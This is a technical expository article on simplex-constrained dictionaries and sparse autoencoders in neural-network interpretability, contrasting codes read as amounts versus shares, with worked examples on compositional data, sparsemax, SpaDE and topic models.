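# Simplex-constrained dictionaries and the meaning of extracted model concepts

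## Dictionaries, codes and the sum-to-one constraint

A simplex-constrained dictionary describes the internal state of a neural network as a mixture of learned vectors, each a candidate for a concept the network uses. The weights on these vectors must be nonnegative and sum to one, so each weight is a fraction of the whole. Most dictionaries in current use don't have this constraint, and their weights can grow without limit. Simplex-constrained dictionaries are used in interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what a trained network computes. Related methods appeared earlier in statistics, remote sensing and analytical chemistry, where scientists have long had to distinguish fractions from absolute amounts.

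### Activations, atoms and codes

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation and written x, for every piece of the input. In a language model, a piece is a token, which is a word or part of one. In a vision model, it is usually a small square patch of the image. The base version of DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images, produces 261 activations per image, each 768 numbers long.

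A single unit tends to respond to several unrelated things, so its activation seldom has a clear meaning. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions, each spread over many units. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with generated images of an elephant, a pink ball, and the two together. In a vision network, the sum of the activations for the elephant and the ball approximated the activation for the joint image. Ten further examples supported the finding, while summing raw pixels did no better than the baseline. However, the score was cosine similarity, which compares directions and ignores lengths, so the average of the two activations would have scored exactly as well as the sum. The experiment is therefore good evidence that concepts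 combine linearly, but it doesn't show whether adding one concept weakens the others.

To separate the overlaid concepts, researchers learn a dictionary: a set of vectors d_1, d_2 and so on, the atoms, from which they can approximately rebuild any activation as a weighted sum,

x ≈ z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … = Σ z_i d_i.

The list of weights z is the code of that activation. After training, the atoms are fixed, while the code changes with each activation. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) treats most concept extraction methods as this one problem under different constraints. K-means clustering gives each activation one atom with weight one. Principal component analysis requires atoms at right angles to each other, and nonnegative matrix factorization forbids negative numbers in both atoms and codes. The sum-to-one constraint is another example.

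The case for treating an atom as a concept rests on the linear representation hypothesis. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal version, in which an activation satisfies the hypothesis if it is a weighted sum of atoms and three conditions hold. First, there are far more atoms than dimensions. Second, the atoms have length one and are nearly perpendicular, so the inner product of any two is at most a small ε in absolute value. Third, at most k of the weights are nonzero, with k much smaller than the number of atoms. The paper's dictionary for DINOv2 has 32,000 atoms for 768 dimensions and uses eight per token, which together account for more than 88 percent of the variance in the activations.

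These conditions concern only the directions, so the size of a weight still needs an interpretation. Chris Olah gives one in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). In his definition of a linear representation, features add when they occur together ("Composition as Addition"), and scaling a feature's vector changes the feature's intensity but not which feature it is ("Intensity as Scaling"). A larger weight on an atom then means more of the same concept. Olah doubts that the definition will last, and later evidence has weakened the case for its simplest version, in which every concept is a single ray. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) collect cases in which a concept occupies a curved surface, such as the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. No single weight measures the change in position from Wednesday to Thursday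 on that circle.

### The standard SAE and its cone

The most common tool for learning such a dictionary is now the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network with one hidden layer. Two formulas describe it:

z = g(Wᵀx + b_e) and x̂ = Dz + b_d.

The encoder computes a score for every atom from the activation x, and the function g turns the scores into a code z. The decoder multiplies the code by the matrix D, whose columns are the atoms, and adds a constant offset b_d to produce the rebuilt activation x̂. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets so that x̂ is close to x and few entries of z are nonzero. In early SAEs, g is the ReLU function, which replaces negative scores with zero, and a penalty on the sum of the code's entries keeps the code sparse. TopK SAEs have no such penalty and instead keep only the K largest scores.

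*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes both functions as projections. ReLU moves the list of scores to the nearest list without negative numbers, and TopK moves it to the nearest such list with at most K nonzero entries. Neither function requires the scores to add up to a fixed total. The penalty in a ReLU SAE only discourages a large sum. Atoms in a TopK SAE compete for the K places, but the selected atoms keep their full scores.

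Combinations of two atoms with nonnegative weights fill the wedge between them, which extends without limit, and combinations of a larger set of atoms fill a cone. The decoder offset moves the tip of the cone away from zero without changing its shape.

The entries need not sum to a fixed total, so by default z_i is read as the amount of concept i in the activation, regardless of what else the activation contains. Fel and colleagues read their DINOv2 codes this way, as a record of which concepts are active and "to what degree". These amounts depend on the lengths of the atoms, since doubling the length of d_i and halving z_i leaves the reconstruction unchanged. SAE training therefore commonly fixes every atom at length one. The amounts may also tend to be too low in ReLU SAEs, because the sparsity penalty shrinks the entries towards zero, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving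 Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*.

### Amounts and shares

A bowl holds 300 grams of flour and 100 grams of butter. These amounts correspond to shares of 75 and 25 percent. Doubling the recipe doubles both amounts but doesn't change the shares. If 400 grams of sugar are added to the original bowl instead, the amount of flour stays the same, but its share drops to 37.5 percent. Dividing each amount by the total gives its share, but the shares alone do not determine the amounts.

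When a code's weights must be nonnegative and sum to one, each weight is one atom's share of the total. The set of all such codes is called the simplex. It is a line segment for two atoms, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. At a corner, one atom has all the weight, and along an edge, the weight is split between two atoms. A sparse code, which has few nonzero weights, therefore lies on a low-dimensional part of the boundary.

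The convex hull of the atoms is the set of points in activation space that codes in the simplex can rebuild. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched tight around the atoms.

Two atoms are enough to show how a hull differs from a cone. Let d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0, 1). The activation (0.75, 0.25) has the code 0.75 and 0.25 whether or not the weights must sum to one. The activation (1.5, 0.5) is twice as far in the same direction. A nonnegative code without a fixed total rebuilds it with the weights 1.5 and 0.5, but weights that sum to one cannot, because the point lies beyond the segment joining the atoms. Both dictionaries give the nearer activation the same code, so the number alone is not enough to tell whether 0.75 is an amount (no fixed total) or a share (weights sum to one).

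The constraint also affects which atoms training finds. *Unsupervised Learning by Convex and Conic Coding* (Lee and Seung, 1996) compared the two kinds of code on images of handwritten digits from US zip codes, with 25 atoms for each digit. In conic coding, where the weights were nonnegative with no fixed total, the atoms for the digit 2 resembled pieces of pen stroke, which combine into a whole numeral. In convex coding, where the weights also had to sum to one, the atoms resembled complete 2s, and a code could only interpolate between them. Both dictionaries are sensible, but the conic concepts are parts that an image can contain in varying amounts, while the convex concepts are templates that an image can resemble to varying degrees.

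The templates classified digits somewhat better than the strokes did. Convex coding misread 5.6 percent of the 2,007 test digits, and conic coding misread 6.8 percent. With 100 templates per digit, the convex error fell to 4.4 percent, while conic dictionaries of more than 50 atoms got worse as their strokes shrank to small spots. Recognition accuracy on small images is weak evidence about which concepts are the right ones. The atoms themselves are more informative, because they show that the constraint does more than rescale the dictionary.

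### Three places for the constraint

So far, the weights that sum to one have been the entries of the code. Several well-known methods apply the same constraint elsewhere, and their names don't reliably show where. *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025) tabulates the differences. Lee and Seung's convex coding requires the weights that rebuild each data point to sum to one. Convex nonnegative matrix factorization does not require this, and the "convex" in its name refers to how it forms its atoms from data points.

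Abdolali and Gillis (2020), in *Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, study how to find atoms and codes such that every code lies on the simplex. In an exact solution, the atoms can lie anywhere, even well outside the data, as long as their convex hull contains the data. In the standard applications, the codes represent proportions, such as the proportion of each material in a pixel of an aerial image or of each topic in a document. Two recent SAEs, the SpaDE of Hindupur and colleagues and the Sparsemax SAE of Wang and colleagues, apply the constraint to codes for model activations by using sparsemax, a function that maps a list of scores to the nearest point of the simplex. Each share is relative to the other shares and to the choice of atoms. Abdolali and Gillis note that the solution is never unique without further conditions, because a larger hull around the same data fits equally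 well but gives different shares.

In an archetypal SAE, each atom is a mixture of data points, d_i = Σ_n w_in x_n, where the weights w_in are nonnegative and sum to one over the data points n. Each atom therefore lies in the convex hull of the data. The codes are nonnegative with no fixed sum, as in an ordinary SAE, and the reconstructions still fill a cone. The design is meant to produce similar dictionaries across training runs, a benefit that *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes to initialization and the choice of metric. The DINOv2 dictionary with 32,000 atoms is of this type. Its atoms were built with sum-to-one weights, but an entry of 0.3 in one of its codes only means that an atom is multiplied by 0.3, and the other entries need not sum to 0.7.

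Classical archetypal analysis, which the statisticians Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman proposed in 1994, constrains both the dictionary and the codes. Each atom must be a mixture of data points, and the method approximates each data point as closely as possible by a mixture of atoms. Alcacer and colleagues apply it to handwritten 9s with three archetypes: a narrow upright one, a narrow sloping one and a wide upright one. Every other 9 then has a share of each archetype, and these shares locate it in a triangle with the archetypes at its corners.

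| Design | What must sum to one | Shape of the reconstructions | Default reading of a code entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | Nothing | Cone over the atoms | Amount |
| Simplex-structured factorization, sparsemax SAEs | The entries of each code | Convex hull of the atoms, which may extend beyond the data | Share |
| Archetypal SAE | The weights that form each atom from data points | Cone over the atoms, inside the cone over the data | Amount, in multiples of the atom |
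| Classical archetypal analysis | Both sets of weights | Convex hull of the atoms, inside the convex hull of the data | Share |

The readings in the last column are defaults because they follow from the design of the dictionary, and the network under study may work differently. For example, the codes in *Into the Rabbit Hull* are amounts, yet Fel and colleagues end by proposing that DINOv2 forms its activations by adding up several mixtures, so that a patch is partly rabbit among the animals and partly brown among the colours. If they are right, the dictionary measures as amounts what the model stores as proportions. The opposite mismatch is just as possible, with a sum-to-one code imposed on a network that stores amounts.

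Whether a code's entries are amounts or shares affects what we can conclude from them. For example, researchers have found SAE entries that respond to sycophantic phrases in a language model. Suppose such an entry falls from 0.6 to 0.3 between two replies. If it is an amount, the second reply involves less of the concept, but if it is a share, the reply may involve as much of the concept as before and more of something else. Researchers therefore need to know when a code lets them say how much of a concept is present, regardless of the rest of the activation, and when it only lets them say what share of the mixture the concept makes up.

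## What a code loses and gains when it must sum to one

### Length and the empty code

The activations (1, 1) and (2, 2) point in the same direction. In a dictionary with the atoms d_1 = (4, 0) and d_2 = (0, 4), nonnegative weights with no fixed total give them the codes (0.25, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), so the second activation has twice as much of each atom. If the weights must also sum to one, every reconstruction lies on the segment between the atoms. The activation (2, 2) is the midpoint of this segment and gets the code (0.5, 0.5) with no error. The midpoint is also the nearest point on the segment to (1, 1), so (1, 1) gets the same code, with an error of √2.

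A code determines its reconstruction, so two different activations can have the same code only if at least one of the reconstructions is wrong. Inside the convex hull, exact codes for activations of different lengths differ, but no single entry measures the length. If the dictionary also had an atom at (1, 1), the code for the activation (1, 1) could put all its weight on that atom and none on d_1. A researcher who looked only at the entry for d_1 would see it fall from 0.5 for (2, 2) to zero for (1, 1) and might conclude that the concept was absent, although (1, 1) has the same direction as (2, 2) and half the length.

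When the total is lost, a change in shares has more than one explanation. The statistician John Aitchison illustrates this in *Compositional Data Analysis* with a planter outside his house. In the evening, a sample contains water, soil and seed in the proportions 3:2:1, and by morning the proportions are 6:2:1. If the planter held 18, 12 and 6 kilos in the evening, rain may have raised the water to 36 kilos, or wind may have blown away half of the soil and seed, leaving 18, 6 and 3 kilos. Both explanations give the same shares, so telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as an empty rain gauge.

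A code that sums to one also cannot be all zeros. With K atoms, at least one share must be 1/K or more. An ordinary SAE can return zero for every atom, leaving only the decoder offset as the reconstruction. In the two-atom example, the activation (0, 0) gets the code (0.5, 0.5) again, but with an error of about 2.8. An activation unrelated to any concept in the dictionary still gets the mixture of concepts that reconstructs it best, and this code can be identical to that of an activation that does contain those concepts. Researchers can detect the problem only from the reconstruction error, so they should read the shares together with it.

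### Atoms as positions

In return, shares do not depend on where the origin is. If a researcher adds the same vector c to every activation, adding c to every atom compensates exactly:

Σ z_i (d_i + c) = Σ z_i d_i + c, because Σ z_i = 1.

Because the codes sum to one, adding the decoder offset b_d to each atom likewise gives a dictionary that needs no offset and has the same codes and reconstructions.

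Amounts, unlike shares, can change when the atoms and the activation all move by the same vector. Moving everything by (1, 1) turns the atoms (4, 0) and (0, 4) into (5, 1) and (1, 5), and the activation (1, 1) into (2, 2). The amounts rise from 0.25 to 0.33 each, even though the activation and the atoms have kept their relative positions. An activation that starts at (2, 2) moves to (3, 3) and keeps its shares of one half. Anyone who reads amounts rather than shares therefore has to decide what counts as zero, for example the network's own zero or the average activation.

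However, the direction of a single atom no longer has a fixed meaning. The original atoms are perpendicular, while the shifted ones have a cosine similarity of 0.38. The shift preserves only the differences between atoms, so the formal linear representation hypothesis's requirement that atoms be nearly perpendicular makes little sense for this kind of dictionary. Hindupur and colleagues therefore propose treating concepts as locations in activation space, with both a direction and a magnitude. In support, they cite a theoretical result on word embeddings, in which the vectors are convex combinations of concepts.

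The second advantage they name is that the entries don't shrink as they do in a ReLU SAE. When the entries always sum to one, a sparsity penalty on the sum is constant, so it can neither pull the entries down nor make the code sparse. The sparsity has to come from the encoder or a different penalty.

### Correlations from a fixed sum

Researchers often look for concepts that occur together by correlating the entries of a code. A fixed sum distorts these correlations. The sum of all shares never varies, so its covariance with any one share is zero. This covariance consists of the share's own variance plus its covariances with all the others, and therefore

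Σ_{j≠i} Cov(z_i, z_j) = −Var(z_i).

Any share that varies must have a negative covariance with at least one other share, regardless of what the network does. Suppose that K shares all have variance σ² and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. The left side is then (K − 1)ρσ² and the right side is −σ², which gives

ρ = −1/(K − 1).

If a code's weights must sum to one and have equal variances, the correlations between pairs of weights average −1/(K − 1), where K is the number of atoms. The average is −1 for two atoms and −0.5 for three. Real data can come close to the formula even when the variances are unequal. *Compositional Data and Log-ratio Analysis* (2017) lists the correlations among the shares of four fatty acids, which average −0.29, where the formula gives −0.33. When the fourth acid is removed and the other shares are rescaled to sum to one, the average is −0.42, where the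 formula gives −0.5.

For a dictionary of 32,000 atoms, the formula gives −0.00003, which is too small to notice, but specialists disagree about whether having many parts solves the problem. Greenacre, Grunsky and colleagues (2022), in *Aitchison’s Compositional Data Analysis 40 Years On*, argue that the distortions become diluted in data with hundreds or thousands of parts. Gloor, Macklaim and colleagues (2017), in *Microbiome Datasets Are Compositional*, write that the effect "cannot be diluted away".

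In a sparse code, the negative correlation that the sum-to-one constraint forces between atoms depends on how many are active, not on the size of the dictionary. If only two atoms are active on a token, their shares are z and 1 − z, so across all tokens where only these two are active, their correlation is exactly −1. If the same eight atoms are active across a set of tokens and their shares have equal variance, their average pairwise correlation is −1/7, or about −0.14.

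A correlation over the whole dataset can hide the negative correlation that the sum constraint forces between active atoms. Suppose that two atoms are active on the same 1 percent of tokens, with no others, and that the first atom's share there is uniformly distributed between zero and one. Over all tokens, the two entries have a correlation of about +0.5, because they are both zero 99 percent of the time. Within the 1 percent, the correlation is −1. The positive correlation arises because the concepts occur together, while the negative one arises only because the two shares must sum to one, so it is not evidence that one concept suppresses the other.

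Friedman and Alm (2012), in *Inferring Correlation Networks from Genomic Survey Data*, measure the risk of spurious correlations by the effective number of parts, which is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares. This is a better measure than the number of parts. Eight equal shares have an effective number of eight, but if one share is 0.93 and the other seven are 0.01 each, the effective number is only about 1.5. In their simulations, where they knew the true correlations, the errors grew as the effective number fell. When one part dominates, changes in its amount move all the other shares in the opposite direction. Its share then correlates negatively with the others, which correlate positively with each other, even if all the underlying amounts are independent. An atom that is active on nearly every token with a large share would have the same effect in a model's codes.

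The statistician Karl Pearson warned in 1897 about what he called spurious correlations between ratios with common parts. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* illustrates the problem with measurements of three human bones, grouped in threes at random. Dividing two of the measurements by the third produces a positive correlation, probably close to 0.5, because a large divisor lowers both ratios. A fixed sum instead biases correlations in the negative direction. According to Aitchison's own history of the subject, the geologist Felix Chayes led the criticism of this negative bias from around 1960, and most scientists ignored the warnings. In the 1980s, Aitchison developed a method that avoids the problem by working with ratios of shares.

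### Dependence on the other atoms

The number of parts also matters because each share depends on which other parts are in the total. Greenacre and colleagues show how much this can change a result, using 6,799 soil samples from a Northern Ireland survey that measured 52 chemical elements. When shares are calculated over all 52, lanthanum and yttrium have a correlation of 0.479. Both are rare earth elements, and a geochemist who studies only the nine rare earths among them would rescale those nine to sum to one. The correlation in the same samples is then −0.344.

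In a sum-to-one code, the other atoms must take over the weight of a deleted atom, so results about shares are always relative to a particular dictionary and may not carry over to a larger dictionary for the same network. An ordinary ReLU SAE is much less sensitive to which other atoms are in the dictionary. Its encoder computes each entry from that atom's own score, so deleting one atom leaves all the other entries unchanged.

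Dropping a part changes the remaining shares but not their ratios. If the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, dropping the third part and dividing by the remaining total gives 0.625 and 0.375. The ratio of the first to the second is 5/3 both before and after. It is also the ratio of the underlying amounts, because the total cancels. Aitchison uses the term "subcompositional coherence" for the requirement that dropping parts should not change results about the rest. Statisticians use the logarithm of the ratio, log(z_i/z_j), which can take any real value and changes only its sign when the two parts swap places. A related version, the centred log-ratio, is the logarithm of each share divided by the geometric mean of all shares.

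One obstacle to using log-ratios for model concepts is that the logarithm of zero is undefined. In the soil data, 1.1 percent of the values were zero, and Greenacre and colleagues replaced them with two thirds of the smallest positive value for the element. A code with eight nonzero entries out of 32,000 is 99.975 percent zeros, so replacing its zeros this way would mean inventing almost all of its values. Most zeros in the soil data also stand for quantities too small for the instrument to detect, while a zero in a sparse code is an exact output of the encoder. Greenacre and colleagues recommend power transformations as an alternative. These approach the logarithm as the power goes to zero, allow zeros in the data, and satisfy coherence closely enough for practical purposes. Another option for a sparse code is to use log-ratios only for atoms that are active on the same token.

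The other obstacle is that deleting an atom from a dictionary differs from dropping a part and rescaling the rest. The sparsemax formula that Hindupur and colleagues use subtracts one common threshold from the scores of all active atoms. If we delete the atom with a share of 0.2 from the example, the threshold falls and the two remaining atoms gain 0.1 each, which brings them to 0.6 and 0.4, provided that no inactive atom rises above the new threshold. Deletion under sparsemax therefore preserves the difference between the remaining active shares, here 0.2, but not their ratio, which falls from 1.67 to 1.5.

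An encoder that always finds the best-fitting code doesn't preserve ratios either. Suppose we add a third atom (6, 2) to the original pair and encode the activation (4, 2). The shares are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Without the third atom, the best point on the segment is (3, 1), with shares of 0.75 and 0.25. The third atom was closer to d_1 than to d_2, so all of its weight moves to d_1, and the ratio between the first two concepts changes from 1:1 to 3:1. Amounts would change here too, from 0.25 and 0.25 to 1 and 0.5, because the atoms overlap. Log-ratios therefore protect against a change in the total, but not against a change in how the dictionary divides up the activation.

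### A slack atom

One way to recover amounts is to add an atom at zero, which takes up the weight the other atoms leave unused. With the atoms (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0), the activation (1, 1) has the code (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), and (2, 2) has the code (0.5, 0.5, 0). Both reconstructions are exact. The first two entries are the same as in the code without a fixed total, so they are amounts again. The activation (0, 0) gets the code (0, 0, 1), which replaces the empty code that the fixed total rules out.

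The slack atom also absorbs the negative correlations. Between the two activations in the example, the amounts of d_1 and d_2 rise together, and only the slack falls. But the slack atom ties the code to a particular origin. If a researcher shifts all the activations and leaves the slack atom at zero, the entries change just as ordinary amounts do. A code can therefore be shift-invariant or have a readable scale, but not both, and adding the slack atom gives it the readable scale.

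Hindupur and colleagues prove in Theorem D.8 that a sum-to-one dictionary can represent whatever standard sparse coding can. They start with activations x = Dz + η, where the atoms have length one and η is noise. They divide every activation by the largest total Σ z_i in the dataset, which divides every code by the same number, so no total exceeds one. They then append a zero atom and give it the remaining weight, 1 − Σ z_i for the rescaled code, so the new code sums to one and the reconstruction stays the same.

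In the example, the atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the activations (1, 1) and (2, 2) have totals of 2 and 4. Dividing by 4 and adding the slack gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). Using atoms of length four has the same effect as dividing the data by 4. One of the two is necessary, because a mixture of atoms of length one can never be longer than one.

The theorem describes the original code z as unconstrained, but the proof only works if z is nonnegative. The proof shows that the entries sum to at most one, which makes the slack weight nonnegative, but it doesn't show that the other entries are nonnegative. For example, suppose the data consist of d_1 and −d_1, with codes (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The largest total is one, so no rescaling is needed, and adding the slack weight turns the second code into (−1, 0, 2). Its entries sum to one, but it is not on the simplex because its first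 entry is negative.

The gap doesn't affect ReLU and TopK SAEs, whose codes have no negative entries, and the paper's definition of sparse coding includes nonnegativity. For codes with negative entries, the construction works if we add a negative copy of every atom, which about doubles the number of atoms, and divide by the largest sum of absolute values. When the number of atoms is finite, a single extra atom is also enough if we place it at −Σ d_i instead of zero and scale the data down far enough, but then every atom can receive some positive weight and the code is no longer sparse.

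Even with nonnegative codes, the theorem establishes what a dictionary can represent, but training may not find that dictionary. The scaling depends on the largest total in the dataset. If that total is 100 times the typical one, a typical code puts 99 percent of its weight on the slack atom. A later activation with an even larger total falls outside the hull. The training method that the theorem concerns also penalizes weight on atoms far from the activation, which discourages the long atoms that the construction requires. A sum-to-one SAE without an explicit slack atom may therefore never learn one.

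### Storing the total

The more direct remedy is to keep the total along with the shares. Any nonnegative code that isn't entirely zero can be written as z = sθ, where s is the sum of its entries and θ is the list of shares. Multiplying the shares by s restores the amounts exactly, and the set of possible reconstructions is a cone again.

Statisticians use the same conversion for topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of topics. Each topic is a list of word probabilities, and a document's topic shares sum to one. Poisson nonnegative matrix factorization is a closely related model without the sum-to-one constraints. It predicts how often each word occurs in a document by adding up topics in varying amounts. Carbonetto, Sarkar and colleagues (2021) prove that the two models are equivalent in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization Algorithms Generally Improve Topic Model Fits*.

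The conversion first rescales each topic so that its word weights sum to one, and multiplies the topic's amounts by the same factor to compensate. It then divides each document's amounts by their total. For example, if a document has amounts 3 and 1 of two topics whose word weights sum to 10 and 30, each topic contributes 30 expected words, so the total is 60 and each share is one half. Dividing the raw amounts by their sum would have given 0.75 and 0.25, which are not the topics' shares of the expected words. The conversion can be reversed if the topic factors and document totals are stored. Every document must have at least one positive amount, because shares can't be computed from a total of zero.

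Carbonetto and colleagues show that the probability of the word counts under the Poisson model equals their probability under the topic model multiplied by the Poisson probability of the document lengths. The best-fitting amounts therefore convert into best-fitting shares. To convert the shares back, one sets the totals to the observed document lengths and chooses any positive scale for each topic. The sum-to-one constraints make fitting harder, so fitting the amounts first and converting them afterwards often gave better topic models in less time.

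Only part of this carries over to SAE codes. Researchers can split any nonempty code into a total and shares, but the shares depend on the units of the atoms. With atoms of length one, the amounts 0.6 and 0.2 give shares of 0.75 and 0.25. If the first atom is twice as long, its amount is 0.3 and the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, with the same reconstruction. Length one is only a convention for atoms, whereas word probabilities provide a natural unit for topics. The result about best fits has no counterpart either, because an SAE minimizes squared error on activations, and an activation has no word count to fix its total in advance. Imposing the constraint during training can also produce different atoms from dividing by the total afterwards, as with Lee and Seung's digits, where the constraint turned pen strokes into whole numerals.

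### SAE codes as topic proportions

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2026) nevertheless argue that ordinary SAEs are best understood as topic models. They apply SAEs to embeddings, vectors that each summarize a whole document or image. In their model, each document has topic shares θ and a random number of contributions. Each contribution has a topic drawn according to θ, a direction close to that topic's atom, and a random strength. The embedding is the sum of these contributions plus noise.

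If there are very many contributions and each is very small, the total strength s follows a gamma distribution, and the embedding is approximately s times the mixture of atoms with weights θ. The SAE code is then a = sθ, which is the same split into a total s and shares θ. For one choice of parameters, the most probable s and θ minimize the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the code, which is the objective of a ReLU SAE. A similar argument covers TopK SAEs, which fix the number of active atoms instead of penalizing the sum.

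In this derivation, the parameter κ measures the overall activity of the contributions. The shares realized in the embedding scatter around the document's true shares θ, and they are close to θ only if κ is large. To obtain the SAE penalty, however, Girrbach and Akata set κ to one. In their model, the variance of a realized share is θ_k(1 − θ_k)/(κ + 1). For a topic with a true share of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.35 when κ is one and 0.05 when κ is 99. With κ set to one, the shares in the code would therefore be a poor guide to the document's topic mix.

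Finding the most probable code a directly, instead of the most probable s and θ, may fix this. The same penalty then follows when κ equals the number of atoms, which is usually in the thousands. Large shares would be reliable, but shares close to one divided by the number of atoms would still have considerable relative error.

The model also assumes that the total is independent of the shares. Researchers can check this substantial assumption on a real SAE by comparing the mix of concepts in codes with small and large totals. Greenacre and colleagues mention that adult fish differ from young ones in their proportions as well as their size. If the mix of concepts in an embedding also varies with the total, a description by shares alone loses information.

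The experiments support the topics themselves better than the proportions. Girrbach and Akata divide SAE codes by their totals, learn which words go with each atom, and merge the atoms into a chosen number of topics. They then ask a language model to find an intruding word among words from a single topic. With 50 topics on five text datasets, the model succeeded 54 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the best competing method and about 17 percent for guessing. This is good evidence that the atoms correspond to coherent themes, but the test uses only each topic's top words, so it can't detect whether a share of 0.6 in some document should have been 0.3. Another test compares active topics with inactive ones, and the survey of image datasets counts the images in which a topic is active at all, even weakly, so neither checks the proportions.

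Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that activation strengths do not always match a topic's importance. A direct test of the proportions would need documents with a known mixture of topics, such as texts that join passages of varying lengths on two subjects. The shares should follow the proportions of the passages, and doubling the length of the whole text should change only the total, if anything. Without such a test, being able to rewrite an SAE code as a total and shares is not evidence that the network works with proportions, because this can be done with any SAE code.

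## Sparse autoencoders whose codes sum to one

### How sparsemax works

An SAE encoder gives every atom a score, and an SAE whose codes sum to one must turn these scores into shares. The usual choice in machine learning is softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum. Its shares are never exactly zero, so with 32,000 atoms every code would have 32,000 active entries. Martins and Astudillo (2016) proposed sparsemax in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*. It maps the scores to the nearest point on the simplex and often gives some atoms a share of exactly zero.

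Finding the nearest point requires only one number, a threshold τ. Sparsemax subtracts τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

z_i = max(v_i − τ, 0),

where v_i is the score of atom i, and τ is the only value for which the entries sum to one. If the k highest-scoring atoms are active, their scores minus kτ must add up to one, so

τ = (sum of the k highest scores − 1) / k.

The correct k is the largest one for which the kth highest score is still above the threshold.

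For the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the threshold with k = 3 would be (1.6 − 1)/3 = 0.2, but the third score is below that, so three atoms are too many. With k = 2, the threshold is (1.5 − 1)/2 = 0.25, and the two largest scores are above it. Subtracting this threshold from them and setting the third entry to zero gives the code (0.65, 0.35, 0).

The number of active atoms depends on how close together the scores are, whereas TopK fixes it in advance. The entries of any two active atoms differ by exactly as much as their scores do, here 0.3.

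### Length becomes purity

Adding 0.5 to every score raises the threshold by 0.5 and leaves the code unchanged. Doubling every score, to 1.8, 1.2 and 0.2, also doubles the gaps between them, and gives a threshold of 1 and the code (0.8, 0.2, 0). If we multiply the original scores by 10/3 or more, the gap between the top two is at least one, and the first atom gets all the weight. If we halve the original scores, the third atom becomes active and the code is about (0.52, 0.37, 0.12).

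If an encoder computes each score as the inner product of the activation with a fixed vector, with no bias, then doubling the activation doubles every score. A longer activation can therefore look purer. In the example, the second atom's entry falls from 0.35 to 0.2 even though its score doubles. A ReLU encoder with the same scores would double every entry.

The lengths of real activations can differ by much more than a factor of two. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) study OthelloGPT, a small transformer that predicts the next move in the board game Othello. At the layer they use, the activation at the first position of a game has a length of about 300, compared with about 23 at the other positions. Scaling an activation up by that ratio would increase a lead of 0.08 between the top two scores to more than one, which would turn a mixture of concepts into a single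 concept. Cao and colleagues exclude the first position when they measure how activations change from move to move.

### Competition between active atoms

The Jacobian, which lists the derivative of every entry with respect to every score, shows how the atoms compete. When m atoms are active, the derivatives among them are

∂z_i/∂v_j = 1 − 1/m if i = j, and −1/m if i ≠ j.

All derivatives that involve an inactive atom are zero. A small increase in one active atom's score therefore raises that atom's entry and lowers every other active entry. In the example, raising the first score from 0.9 to 1.0 while the second stays the same changes the code from (0.65, 0.35, 0) to (0.7, 0.3, 0). With eight active atoms, an increase of 0.08 in one score adds 0.07 to its own entry and subtracts 0.01 from each of the other seven, provided all eight stay active.

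When one atom's score rises under sparsemax, every other active atom loses the same amount of weight, regardless of its size. A loss of 0.01 hardly affects an entry of 0.5 but removes an entry of 0.01. Softmax instead reduces the other atoms in proportion to their weights, so the ratios between them stay the same. Under sparsemax, the log-ratio of two concepts can therefore change because the score of a third has risen.

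If only one atom is active, its entry is one and the entry's derivative with respect to the atom's score is zero. Raising the score further doesn't change the code, so the entry is the same whether the score is barely high enough to give the concept all the weight or far higher than necessary.

### SpaDE and its distances

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder) around two properties they expect concepts in networks to have. The first is that a flat boundary can't always separate one concept from the rest. A ReLU SAE atom is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can't isolate such a concept. The second is that some concepts vary along many more dimensions than others, but TopK uses the same number of atoms for every concept.

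In SpaDE, each atom d_i has a prototype w_i, a point in activation space. The encoder multiplies the squared distance from the activation x to each prototype by −λ, then applies sparsemax to these scores to get the weights z_i, so the nearest prototypes get the most weight. Training adjusts λ, which is positive, and a larger λ makes the codes sparser by widening the gaps between scores. The decoder mixes the atoms, which start out equal to their prototypes but can move away from them. The training objective adds a locality penalty, Σ z_i ‖x − w_i‖², to the reconstruction error. This penalty, taken from an earlier method, K-Deep Simplex, discourages putting weight on distant prototypes.

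The distances matter less than they seem to. Expanding a score gives

−λ‖x − w_i‖² = −λ‖x‖² + 2λ w_i·x − λ‖w_i‖².

The term −λ‖x‖² is the same for every atom, so it can be dropped, because adding a constant to all scores doesn't change sparsemax's output. The remaining score, 2λ w_i·x − λ‖w_i‖², is linear in x with a fixed bias. SpaDE's encoder is therefore an ordinary linear encoder with sparsemax in place of ReLU and biases that depend on the lengths of the prototypes.

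In their blog post *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) write that distances capture magnitude-sensitive structure that encoders with linear transforms cannot. But the appendix to their paper contains the same cancellation, and they conclude there that the code is piecewise linear in x. SpaDE's flexibility must therefore come from the competition between atoms together with the biases. A TopK encoder with the same biases and no ReLU would select the K nearest prototypes, so it too would respond to position as well as direction. The paper doesn't test such an encoder, and its experiments can't show how much of SpaDE's advantage comes from the sum-to-one constraint.

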